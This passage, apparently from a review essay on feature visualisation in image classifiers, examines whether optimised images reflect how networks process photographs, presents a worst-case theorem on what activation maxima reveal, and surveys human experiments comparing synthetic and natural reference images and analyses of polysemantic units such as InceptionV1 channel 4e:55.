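The gap in the earliest layers matters least, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. The gap in the middle layers matters more, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects. The rise in similarity near the end isn't very reassuring, because those layers feed directly into the class score that the optimisation increased.

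Optimised images might fail this test because they are unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks are typically 10% to 15% less accurate on it, and NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In most layers, the network processed photographs of the same class from either collection much more similarly than it processed optimised images and ImageNet photographs. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though optimised images may be far stranger than anything in NINCO. The control also compares unfamiliar photographs with each other. Comparing sketches of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to the original test, because only one image in each pair would be unusual.

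Layout may also explain part of the gap. The correlation treats each channel at each position as a separate neuron, which gives the first convolution alone 802,816 neurons. Optimised images often repeat an object across the frame, while photographs tend to show it once, near the middle. The same channels could therefore be active for both kinds of image but at different positions, which would lower the correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much layout matters.

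These results are still good evidence that the 2017 method's images for class units have unusual effects on the middle layers of InceptionV1. They are weaker evidence about units in early layers, such as the curve channel 3b:379, because there are fewer preceding layers in which the network could process synthetic images and photographs differently.

### Whether the output depends on the usual channels

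Correlations can show that two images produce different activations, but not whether the difference matters to the output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested this by switching channels off. They studied optimised masks, which are related to optimised images. A mask keeps some parts of a photograph and replaces the rest with a plain colour, and it is optimised to keep the parts that best preserve the class score.

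Starting with the intact photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, each time choosing the channel that lowered the class probability most. They stopped when the probability had halved, then scored the masked photographs with those channels still off.

After the channels behind the original prediction were switched off, masks made by unconstrained optimisation kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50. Masks from the other methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any of the masks. The networks therefore reached the right answer from the unconstrained masks largely without using the channels behind the original prediction.

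The same optimisation, starting from an all-black image, also made GoogLeNet predict the requested class for 98% of targets. That share fell to 0.2% or less when Zhang and McMillan blocked updates that pushed activations away from their values on the original photograph.

This shows that optimisation can produce inputs that the network processes unusually, but not how often this happens when making images of units. The test is also imperfect, because switching channels off puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that covered image patches failed to distinguish the unconstrained masks from those of two standard methods. The test would still be worth trying on optimised images. If an optimised image of a cat kept its score without the channels that photographs of cats depend on, that would be stronger evidence of different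 processing than a low correlation.

### Methods that stay closer to the natural route

The method in *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph and penalises changes to its early-layer activations. *Feature Accentuation* repeated the layer comparison using Pearson's correlation averaged over all layers. Ordinary optimised images again scored low, but the accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other, so the paper calls them "supernatural".

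Any good prototype of a class would score above the natural baseline. Suppose each photograph's activations are a pattern common to the class plus an equal amount of individual variation. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, while the common pattern alone correlates at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each photograph. Exaggerating a class's typical features could raise the score in a similar way.

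Starting from a photograph helps because the new image inherits many of its activations. Copying can't fully explain the benefit, because stronger penalties kept the images closer to the original photograph but worsened their match with the class in later layers. A moderate penalty worked best. With no penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary optimised ones.

VITAL matches an image's activations to those of real photographs, so one would expect it to do well too. Görgün and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between the set of activations for synthetic images and the set for real photographs, in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. The distance was 59 for VITAL, 361 for MACO and 422 for the 2017 method. This is a big improvement, but VITAL optimises for something very similar to this measure, and even the 2017 method's images came closest to photographs in the last layers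 in Geirhos and colleagues' test.

The middle of the network would provide a more demanding test. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 was enough to produce good images. Comparing layers in the blocks between them would show whether the network also processes those images as it does photographs where the optimisation didn't require it to.

Zhou and colleagues compared the quality of images from EnergyDPS, which steers a diffusion model, with that of images from other methods at similar activations. On one automatic measure, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. Realism probably makes a network more likely to process an image as it would a photograph, but it doesn't guarantee this, because adversarial examples also look like ordinary photographs.

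Researchers don't always want a synthetic image that the network processes as it would a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that exposing a spurious cue, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right, may require an image that departs from the original.

### What a maximum can prove

A unit's activation is a function of 150,528 variables, and an optimised image gives its value at only one point, even if the network processes that image exactly as it does photographs. Geirhos and colleagues asked what a researcher could guarantee about the rest of the function from such a point. They generously assumed that the researcher knows the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and the activations themselves, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The researcher may use these in any way to predict the unit's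 activation $f(x)$ on other images.

A researcher who ignores the images can always guess the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the images guarantees anything better. For every unit $f$ and every prediction rule, there is another unit $f'$ with the same two images and activations for which the rule's prediction $\hat{f}$ satisfies

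$$\max_x |f'(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof needs only two simple functions. Let $x$ be the share of a wheel that is visible in a picture, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

| Share of wheel visible | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

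Both units have an activation of 0 with no wheel and 1 with a whole wheel, and they differ everywhere in between. With half a wheel, $f_1$ is at its minimum and $f_2$ is at its maximum, so any single prediction of the activation is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch where several pictures tie for the lowest or highest activation. Giving those stretches a slight slope removes the ties and barely changes the gap between the functions.

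Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect.

| What the researcher knows about the function | What the two images guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It consists of linear pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | Nothing better than the midpoint |
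| It is convex (never curves downwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | Useful predictions only if the limit is low |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | Nothing better than the midpoint in the worst case |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | The whole function |

A limit on steepness can help. Both wheel units rise with a slope of 2 at some point. If the researcher knew that the slope never exceeded 1, the function could only rise from 0 to 1 in a straight line, so the two images would determine all of it.

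More surprisingly, the most activating image for a linear unit reveals the sign of every weight but not its size. Pixel values have limits, so this image sets each value to its maximum where the weight is positive and its minimum where the weight is negative. For example, with two pixels whose values range from 0 to 1, the units $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$ and $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$ both reach their maximum of 1 when only the first pixel is on and their minimum of 0 when only the second is. But with both pixels on, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

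Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the optimisation can solve this particular problem. For instance, if the optimisation fixes the image's norm, as Erhan and colleagues originally did, and leaves its values otherwise free, the best image is proportional to the weights. A prior can therefore sometimes make an image more informative as well as more natural.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often training produces units that would mislead a researcher. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce, but they leave open how likely this is. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that synthetic images help people predict activations, though less than photographs do. This is consistent with the theorem, because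 people's way of interpreting the images may happen to suit many real units, even though people can't tell from the images alone which units those are.

If simple functions are easier to infer from a maximum, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1 by starting from top-activating photographs and measuring how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps were easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between direction change and interpretability. But a second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, had no relationship with interpretability, so the evidence that more linear units are easier to understand is weak at best.

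### Which objections also apply to photographs

Top-activating images are photographs, so the objection that synthetic images take a different route through the network does not apply to them. They also pass the layer comparison automatically, so passing is little evidence that they are good explanations. The network processes the clock photographs for channel 3b:379 normally, yet they suggest the wrong answer about what the channel responds to. A realistic synthetic image can have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an image of a cow on grass could pass even if the unit responded only to the grass.

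The objection about maxima applies to both methods. Nine top-activating images give the function's value at only nine points, and two units can have the same activations on all nine but differ on other photographs. If the top nine all show whole wheels, $f_1$ and $f_2$ have an activation of 1 on all of them. However, a search also records activations for the rest of the dataset, including photographs with half a wheel. A researcher who looks at those will see the difference, so the problem is showing only the top-ranked images.

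Testing a description of a unit on random photographs can also show how often the description is likely to be wrong, which a maximum can't. Suppose a researcher uses the description to predict whether the unit will be active on 300 randomly chosen photographs, and is right every time. If the description were wrong for at least 1% of such photographs, the chance of 300 correct predictions would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. This calculation needs no assumptions about the function the unit computes. However, most units are inactive most of the time, so a prediction of "inactive" would usually be right. The researcher should therefore test separate random samples of photographs that activate the unit and photographs that don't.

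Optimised images can't support this calculation, because they aren't a random sample of the inputs the network normally receives, but they can suggest a description to test. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using them to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion, and combining them with other methods, including photographs.

Both synthetic visualisations and top-activating images can be manipulated to deceive. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Even using both kinds of image together may mislead an auditor who didn't train the model. Testing predictions on the auditor's own random sample of photographs is safer because the results hold even if the network has been altered, though only for photographs like those in the sample.

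## Which images help people predict a unit's response

Optimised images are supposed to have a big advantage over photographs because optimisation, according to *Feature Visualization*, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". A photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the dog's face too, while optimisation should add the face only if that raises the activation. The article also credits photographs with showing more varied examples across the whole range of activations.

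This claim about what an optimised image contains has practical value only if people understand the unit better from such images than from photographs. Understanding is hard to measure directly, so researchers have asked people to predict how a unit will respond to new images.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments on channels of InceptionV1, with 10 and 23 participants. Each trial showed two photographs in the middle of the screen, one of those that activate the channel most and one of those that activate it least. In the main version, nine reference images on one side strongly activated the channel, and nine on the other side produced low activation. Participants picked the middle photograph they thought also strongly activated the channel, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs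 or synthetic images made with the 2017 method.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who saw no reference images did little better. So the synthetic images helped, but the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more.

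The gap is larger than it looks, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose participants know the answer in a fraction $k$ of trials and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$, so an accuracy of 92% corresponds to knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and 82% corresponds to knowing it in 64%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the second experiment suggests it is even wider.

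Participants who saw photographs were also more confident when they answered correctly, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs helped more in most of the layers tested. People who knew about convolutional networks or feature visualisation did about as well as people who didn't, and both groups did better with photographs.

Critics had also suspected that published visualisations look clear because researchers pick the best ones. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and photographs helped them more than synthetic images did on both sets. The comparison had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

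Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret. The images for channels that people found easy tended to show clear shapes or parts of objects. For some other channels, the researchers were surprised that anyone had answered correctly and couldn't explain how.

### Whether the test favours photographs

The test may have favoured the photographs, because the images in the middle and the natural references were all photographs with extreme activations, while the synthetic references did not look like photographs. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images, so a fair test should use natural images. They add that synthetic images are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to because they don't have to look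 natural. If so, the extra precision should also help people predict responses to photographs.

This is a good reply for anyone whose aim is to predict activations on photographs. But the test can't show whether participants have understood the cause of the activation. Take the unit from earlier that responds to wheels, where 95% of wheel photographs also show a road. Suppose that 10% of the weakly activating photographs show a road as well. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit responds to roads will pick the photograph with a road, or guess if both or neither have one. The probability of a right answer is

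$$0.95 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9) = 0.925.$$

Someone with entirely the wrong idea about the unit can be right 92.5% of the time. The photographs in the middle come from the same part of the activation range as the natural references and tend to contain the same irrelevant things. The experiment therefore shows that photographs help people predict activations, but leaves open whether optimised images are better at isolating causes.

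### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Comments on this experiment, including some from Chris Olah, prompted Zimmermann and colleagues to test the causal claim more directly in 2021. They reasoned that people who understand what causes an activation should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is removed.

Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, each with a plain-coloured patch of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy the patch sat where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it sat where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

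The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions. One group saw nine synthetic reference images, and another saw nine top-activating photographs. A third group saw a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, the combination that *Feature Visualization* recommends in principle. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and the last group saw no reference images.

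Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants were 67% accurate with synthetic images, compared with 60% without any references. Groups shown the other three kinds of reference image scored 66% to 67%. All four kinds were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The two lead researchers also did the task themselves and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

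*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines explanation utility as people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without one. In these results, the utility of synthetic images was only 7 percentage points, compared with about 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. Even those 7 points may overstate how much people learned about the units, because people would have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied region.

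These results count against the practical version of the causal claim. If photographs mislead people about causes and optimised images don't, the group with optimised images should have done better. However, the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect an advantage. The blurred photographs highlighted the most important patch in each reference image, yet accuracy with them still didn't exceed 67%. This suggests that something other than the quality of the references limited people's performance. The occluding patch covers 16% of a 224-by-224 image, so it often hides several things at once, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar activations. People tended to score higher when the activations differed more.

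The test also didn't specifically make people choose between the cause of a unit's response and something that often accompanies that cause. The second patch went wherever it lowered the response least, which might be an empty corner. Someone who thought the wheel unit responds to roads would then see a road in both copies and have to guess. A stricter version would cover the wheel in one copy and the road in the other. That person would then choose the wrong answer every time, and any advantage of optimised images should be much easier to see.

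### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network the 2017 method was developed for. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1 to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million weights. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

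With photographs as references, people's accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for InceptionV1. Larger networks might have been expected to do better, because they have room to give each concept its own unit, which should reduce superposition, and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tested both. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found one step of the available method hard to justify.

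The settings of the 2017 method might have suited InceptionV1 better than the other networks. To reduce this problem, the researchers adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the variety term for each network, so that the images activated their units to a comparable degree. They didn't retune everything, so the settings may still explain some of the disadvantage of synthetic images in the other networks, but not the result for InceptionV1.

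Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP. They took the strongly activating photograph in the middle from the 99th percentile instead of the very top of the ranking, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs did. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. When the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles, accuracy with natural references fell further. The researchers didn't test synthetic images at those levels because the scores were already so low.

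This is a serious limitation of both kinds of reference image. People who can recognise the photographs that produce the most extreme activations know little about how the unit responds to other images. The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair because a unit might respond to different things at different activation levels. They argue that this is unlikely because the activations have a single peak and tail off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. But a unit with a smooth distribution could still respond to different things at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng's snow channel, which is also in ResNet-50, responds to dog-like animals at lower activations. A participant could interpret the reference images for such a unit perfectly and still fail the task.

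### Replacing people with a measure of similarity

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), had a program do the two-photograph task.

The program uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. The strongly and weakly activating photographs are $q^+$ and $q^-$, and the two sets of references are $E^+$ and $E^-$. The program's probability of answering correctly is

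$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha \big[\, s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-) \,\big]\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is, and the researchers fitted it to a small share of the human results. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.25, which is positive, so the program is more likely than not to be right. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials.

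The scores closely matched the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82 across units. The researchers then used the program to choose new units from two networks. From each network they took the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, none of which people had seen before. A new group of 236 participants did much better on the easy units than on the hard ones.

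The program's success supports another objection to the task, that it mainly rewards people for noticing resemblance. Borowski and colleagues make much the same point on their project page, where they say that participants in effect judge which photograph looks more like the strongly activating references. The program only compares resemblance, without a description of the unit or any information about causes, yet it predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the data allow. This shows that people could solve the task by similarity alone, though it doesn't prove that they do.

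A unit can also score highly without the network having learned anything. When the researchers tracked a ResNet-50 through training, its units scored above chance before training started, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes develop first and gradually give way to more complex ones. A unit that is easy to match by eye may therefore be of little help in understanding how the trained network works.

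Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from how many of their units scored close to chance. The reference images were photographs, so these results compare networks but not the two kinds of image.

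### Newer synthetic images

All comparisons so far between natural and synthetic references have used versions of the 2017 method. Newer methods make much clearer images, which might help people more. One of them, MACO, did better than the 2017 method in Fel and colleagues' test with partly covered photographs.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with a similar task in 2025. Besides collecting ratings and descriptions from 58 people, they ran a separate study in which 42 people predicted activations for four class units and nine inner units of ResNet-50.

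| Method | Class units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 90% | 87% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |

People predicted the responses of inner units best with VITAL's images. For class units, VITAL tied with DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of the network's activations. People were also most confident with VITAL's images. But the differences are based on few answers. The percentages for class units are consistent with one answer per person for each method, which would put VITAL ahead of MACO by three answers out of 42. For inner units, they are consistent with three answers per person, which would make the lead eight out of 126.

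The scores are also far higher than the 67% that the 2017 method achieved in the original covering experiment, so the trials were probably easier. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw no references, so it isn't clear how much of this accuracy came from the images. The study is reasonable evidence that VITAL is more helpful than earlier synthetic methods, but it doesn't show whether VITAL is as helpful as top-activating images, because they report no results for people who saw photographs. The ratings of EnergyDPS don't show whether that method is as helpful as top-activating images either.

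Adding VITAL to the original experiment would be fairly easy. Each participant saw only one kind of reference, so researchers could recruit a new group without repeating the others. The result would be particularly interesting for inner units, because VITAL uses top-activating patches to make its images. If people predicted a unit's response no better with these images than with the patches themselves, there would be little reason to make them for this purpose.

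### Better tasks

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the two-photograph task. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was still 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could use the weakly activating references to work out what the unit didn't respond to, then choose the other photograph.

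These baselines matter most when comparing networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but subtracting the baselines reverses their order. Elimination probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic images, because photographs were still more helpful when Borowski and colleagues ran versions without weakly activating references.

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating wrong options. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active, and the researchers use a heatmap to score the click. In the other, people describe the feature in their own words, and the researchers compare each description with image patches that activate the feature and with other people's descriptions. They used these tasks to study SAE features in six vision transformers, analysing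 13,400 answers from 377 people.

Clicking comes closer to testing what causes an activation, because someone who thinks that the wheel unit responds to roads will click on the road instead of the wheel. But the score depends on the heatmap being right, and heatmaps can also misidentify causes. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap, and the networks ranked in broadly the same order.

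Their results also suggest that people's confidence can be misleading. People felt most sure of their descriptions for DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and their descriptions agreed least. The greater confidence that people reported with photographs in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself that photographs help more, although people were also more accurate with them.

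Every participant in this study saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the results can't show which of these helped. Giving each kind of image to a separate group would make the clicking task a good test of the causal claim.

### Finding unexpected behaviour

None of these tasks tests whether an image helps someone discover that a network has learned something strange, such as the muscular arm in the 2015 images of dumbbells. Noticing the arm would not help a participant in the two-photograph task. The strongly activating photograph would almost certainly contain a dumbbell, so people who had missed the arm would also choose that photograph. The task uses ordinary photographs with extreme activations, for which a strange response and the expected one usually lead to the same answer.

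Borowski and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They describe their task as only one way to measure how informative an explanation is, and say that it can't show how useful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues defended the task, arguing that it closely resembles how researchers use these images. It does resemble the work of someone who looks at a few images and guesses what a unit responds to, but it is less like the work of someone who is searching for a fault and can follow up a suspicious image with further tests.

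*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a measure that would suit this purpose better. Debugging utility is the proportion of errors that people fix with an explanation minus the proportion they fix without one. To compare the two kinds of image, researchers could train networks with known faults, then ask one group to find and repair the faults using photographs and another group to do so using synthetic images. Synthetic images that looked nothing like photographs could still score higher if they exposed the faults.

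## Units that respond to several things

In most of these experiments, people saw one set of reference images per unit and had to work out what the images had in common. This is harder when the set contains both cats and cars, as it does for channel 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Such a mixture can also be interpreted in different ways.

Some units respond to one concept that has many appearances. A class unit for "grocery store" should be active for both rows of vegetables and a shopfront, which are two facets of the same concept. A polysemantic unit responds to things that seem unrelated. Superposition is the leading explanation of why polysemantic units exist, but training may instead have gone badly, or the images may share something that nobody has noticed.

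### A unit that weights two concepts

A linear example shows why the two kinds of image can differ for a unit that responds to several things. Suppose a layer represents "cat" and "car" as two directions at right angles. Let $p$ be the amount of cat in an image and $q$ the amount of car, with $p^2 + q^2 \le 1$. One unit weights the concepts equally, so its activation is $0.71p + 0.71q$. Another weights cat much more heavily, with an activation of $0.95p + 0.31q$.

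| Image | $p$ | $q$ | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Equal blend | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Mostly cat | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

For the unit with equal weights, optimisation produces an equal blend of cat and car, because the blend activates the unit 41% more than either one alone. Hardly any photographs show such a hybrid, so the top-activating images are some cats and some cars. Someone who saw only the hybrid might think the unit needs both at once. The photographs show that either one is enough, but not that the unit's responses to the two add together.

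Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, deliberately made a hybrid of this kind. He used a small version of the vision network DINOv3, which turns each image into 384 numbers, and optimised pixels until those numbers pointed in a chosen direction. One direction produced corn kernels, another produced a triumphal arch, and the two combined produced an arch made of corn kernels. Jensen knew the two concepts in advance, but a researcher who saw the corn arch as the optimised image for an unknown unit would have to guess whether it came from two concepts or from one odd one.

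The unit with unequal weights is worse, because both methods miss the cars. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of cars, with the amount of cat or car spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest activation from a car photograph is 0.31. Every photograph with a cat amount above 0.33 ranks higher, which puts about 670 cats ahead of the first car. The optimised image contains some car, but this adds only 0.05 to the activation, so an image prior could easily remove it or a viewer could mistake it for noise. To find the cars, a researcher has to look at photographs with lower activations.

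Unlike the unit in this example, most real units have a threshold. If the unit with equal weights subtracts 0.6 and replaces negative results with zero, a cat alone gives 0.11 and the blend gives 0.40. The blend's activation is then nearly four times the cat's, up from 1.4 times without the threshold. Other units behave more like a maximum, because layers that pool neighbouring values keep only the largest. A unit that computes the larger of $p$ and $q$ has an activation of 1 for a pure cat and 0.71 for the blend. Optimising the input for this unit produces a cat or a car, depending on the starting noise, and never a blend.

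It may also be impossible to blend the two concepts in one picture, because a patch of pixels can't be fully fur and fully paintwork, and a compromise might activate neither the fur channels nor the metal ones. If the target is a whole channel rather than one neuron, the optimisation can put a cat in one corner and a car in another. So a unit may respond to a second concept even if its optimised image shows one clear object, and a hybrid image doesn't prove that the unit responds to a mixture in normal use.

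### Recovering the separate images

Nguyen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) by choosing where the optimisation starts. They collected images that activate a unit, recorded each image's activations in a late layer, and compressed these to two dimensions so that similar images lay close together. They divided the images into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimisation from each average. Because the optimisation only climbs to a nearby local maximum, starting from an average of shopfronts produces a shopfront, and starting from an average of vegetable shelves produces shelves.

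This method works well for facets that the dataset contains but can't find any others. The number of clusters is fixed in advance, so a unit with one facet still gets ten pictures. If all ten look alike, that is fairly good evidence that the unit has only one facet, at least among the clustered images. If they differ, some of the difference may come from the starting averages.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) recovers facets without photographs. It optimises several images at once and adds a term that rewards them for being different. For each image, it takes a layer's activations and calculates how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. This gives a table of numbers $G$, known as a Gram matrix, which people also use to copy the style of a painting. The term that the loop tries to raise, along with the activations, is

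$$D = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert \, \lVert G_b \rVert},$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over the images. Each fraction is 1 if two images have the same pattern of channels and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

The Gram matrix sums over all positions, so it describes which textures and parts are in an image much better than how they are arranged. Two pictures with the same outline, one in fur and one in metal, can have very different Gram matrices. This helps find facets, but it matters a great deal for 4e:55.

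Other methods split the unit itself into separate directions. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) also groups a unit's top images by the activations they produce across the layer. Each group gives a direction, called a concept vector, for which the researcher can optimise a separate image. The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the groups. In the example above, the cat photographs would give the direction for $p$ and the car photographs the direction for $q$, so optimising for each would produce separate images of a cat and a car instead of a hybrid.

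PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, instead estimates how much every unit in earlier layers contributed to the activation for each top image. It then groups the images that activate the unit through the same earlier units. Each group defines a "virtual" neuron that keeps only that group's inputs. In tests on ResNets trained on ImageNet, the images separated by PURE were more consistent, as measured with CLIP, than those grouped by activations.

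I think grouping by cause is the better way to tell facets from unrelated concepts, because it doesn't depend on whether a person sees a resemblance.

A unit has one function if cats and cars both activate it through the same channels for slanted edges, but two if cats activate it through whisker channels and cars through windscreen channels. The estimates of how much each channel contributed can be wrong, though, and PURE, like the other clustering methods, uses only the images that the search returned.

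### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

An SAE decomposes a whole layer at once. Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to InceptionV1's early layers and found that some polysemantic neurons split into simpler features, and that neurons nobody had been able to interpret contributed to interpretable features. Gorton also found curve features at orientations missing from the well-known family of curve channels, which includes 3b:379.

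The missing curves are weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis, though they are often taken as a success for it. Orientation is continuous. If one channel responds best to curves at 30 degrees and another at 60, a curve at 45 degrees activates both moderately, and an SAE may well give that pattern its own feature. The layer therefore represents more orientations than it has curve channels, but the network hasn't necessarily packed unrelated things together.

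In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied layers 4a to 4e, including the layer that contains channel 55, 4e. A k-sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps only a fixed number of features active for each input. Each of these layers runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches, and Bozoukov found examples in every layer of related features grouped in the same branch. The pattern seemed consistent across layers, which suggests that the features are organised to some degree rather than scattered wherever there was room. But the evidence consists of examples, and SAE features need to be compared with random baselines before anyone relies on them heavily.

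### The cat and car neuron

*Feature Visualization* first made channel 4e:55 known in 2017, as an example of a unit that responds to a strange mixture of things. The channel's images, optimised with the diversity term, included cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. They took the whiskers, fur and car bodywork in those images as evidence against a subtle shared feature.

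Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used the example to explain to general readers why single neurons were the wrong unit to study. Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders for the same reason.

Nick Cammarata, one of the people behind the 2020 description, has since changed his mind. He also led the work on curve detectors and is a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he describes opening the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times. This time he spent a few seconds considering what single thing they might show, and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

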